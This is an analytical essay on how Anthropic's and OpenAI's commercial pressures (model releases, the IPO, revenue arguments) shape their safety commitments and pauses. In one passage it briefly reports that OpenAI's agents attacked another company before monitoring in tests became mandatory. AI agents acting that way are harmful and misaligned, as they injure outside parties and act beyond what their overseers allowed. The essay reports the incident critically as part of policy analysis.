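OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Astra accounted for about 13 percent of AI spending among companies that use the expense platform Ramp, compared with 8 percent for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models, OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic for the first time in more than two and a half years. Some investors considering Anthropic's initial public offering told Reuters they were reassessing the company's position. One source said Anthropic was evaluating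 the next model's safety as part of its decision. Anthropic declined to comment.

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, ten days after the essay. OpenAI released two models on the same day (Schoon, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol & Luna both launch today*). Reuters had not named the model its sources were describing, so they may have meant Opus 5.5 or a later one.

On November 9 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at a price 20 percent below Astra's (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, 2026). It was also a better model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

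Anthropic's shares began trading ten days later. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed. The offering and a private sale to seven technology companies brought Anthropic about $118 billion before expenses. On November 30, Amodei announced the pause in general releases.

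The dates fit the cynical explanation that Anthropic kept releasing models while it needed investors and became cautious once it had their money, but they do not prove it. Amodei's September essay had not asked developers to stop training models, and releasing a carefully tested Fable 5.2 could be consistent with it. The delay in training the next generation also began in November, but Amodei did not give the day, so Anthropic may have decided on it before the sale. And a pause can still hurt a company after it has sold its shares, since its public shareholders can sell theirs.

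Even on the charitable reading, Anthropic's practice changed more slowly than Amodei's stated beliefs. After he called for a slower pace in September, the company released at least two more models before delaying one, during the weeks when a delay would have hurt it most with investors. It kept its promise to admit outside evaluators in that time, but this did not require it to give up a sale.

Both companies also seem to need less evidence to loosen a costly rule than to adopt one. OpenAI relaxed its limits on GPT-3 when its experience suggested they did little good. But it made monitoring mandatory in tests only after its agents had attacked another company, although staff had seen warning signs six weeks earlier. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its evidence about biological risk was ambiguous. Anthropic's November delays are the main exception, because it says no incident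 prompted them.

### What people outside the companies accept

People who own no shares in the companies can still have a stake in this argument. Some critics have spent years predicting disaster, and others hope to work for the companies. A person's agreement is most informative when it goes against what they would like to believe.

By that standard, iterative deployment has decent support for moderately dangerous systems. Gans's model favors early adoption when society can reverse it, and Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of OpenAI, accepted the method for the models of early 2025. Neither supports it for systems that could do irreversible harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model supports learning from gradual scaling, but with a regulator setting the maximum speed.

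The race to the top has also drawn only partial agreement. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's plan deeply flawed and doubts that Anthropic will end up with even a month's lead to use for safety. But CA23 concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. In 2024, almost two years before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that voluntary commitments like Anthropic's were not a bad thing but "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

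*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) leaves open whether being paid billions of dollars changes the morality of building a dangerous technology more safely than others would. But it argues that anyone who takes on such a project because they cannot stop the race has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. This is a fair standard for Anthropic, because Amodei has said he wants to change the incentives rather than just respond to them.

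### Why the companies say they need the money

The best reply to all this is that if safety research requires frontier models, somebody has to pay for them. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that he expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion that year and perhaps $10 billion in the next generation. FTX's entire investment would have paid for half of one $1 billion model. OpenAI had made the same argument for selling access to GPT-3.

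Revenue also gives a company influence. Rivals have little reason to copy a failing company, and a government is more likely to consult one whose models matter to the economy. On this view, the companies had to make money to apply what they had learned, and the profitability of their conclusions is no reason to doubt them.

Anthropic extended this reasoning to pauses in June 2026. Quartz describes a post in which Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Clark compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, in remarks to CNN. But the post argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would change who was leading without giving society the deliberation it needed. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the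 same conditions and be able to check on each other. That would be difficult, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and any laboratory that kept going could take the lead.

Anthropic published this in the same week that it filed confidentially for its IPO, when investors would have been glad to read that it did not intend to stop. The argument is still sound, but only against a long pause by one company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that paused alone for a year could therefore expect to lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic's own six-week delay shows that a company can survive slowing down alone for a while.

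The argument from revenue has a similar limit. It justifies earning enough to stay close to the frontier, but taken further it would excuse any profitable decision, since more money always means more research and more influence. The amount a company needs also depends on what its rivals spend. When one company uses its revenue to build larger models, the others must spend more to keep up, so they have to sell more. If Anthropic needs $500 billion worth of computing power to remain influential, that is partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have been outspending each other.

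Organizations can also do some safety research without selling anything. METR and Redwood Research studied the behavior of OpenAI's agents in detail without building a frontier model, because OpenAI gave them access. Somebody still had to build the models, but the need for safety research does not by itself show that every organization doing it must compete.

Investors may want something in return for their money, as Perrigo warned when Anthropic was much smaller. The company has some protection because it is a public benefit corporation, whose board may legally weigh its mission against profit, and because a trust whose members own no shares can elect some of the directors. Amodei says this gives Anthropic more room to sacrifice profits for safety. The structure permits such a sacrifice but doesn't require it, and before November 2026 the company had never had to explain a delay to public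 shareholders.
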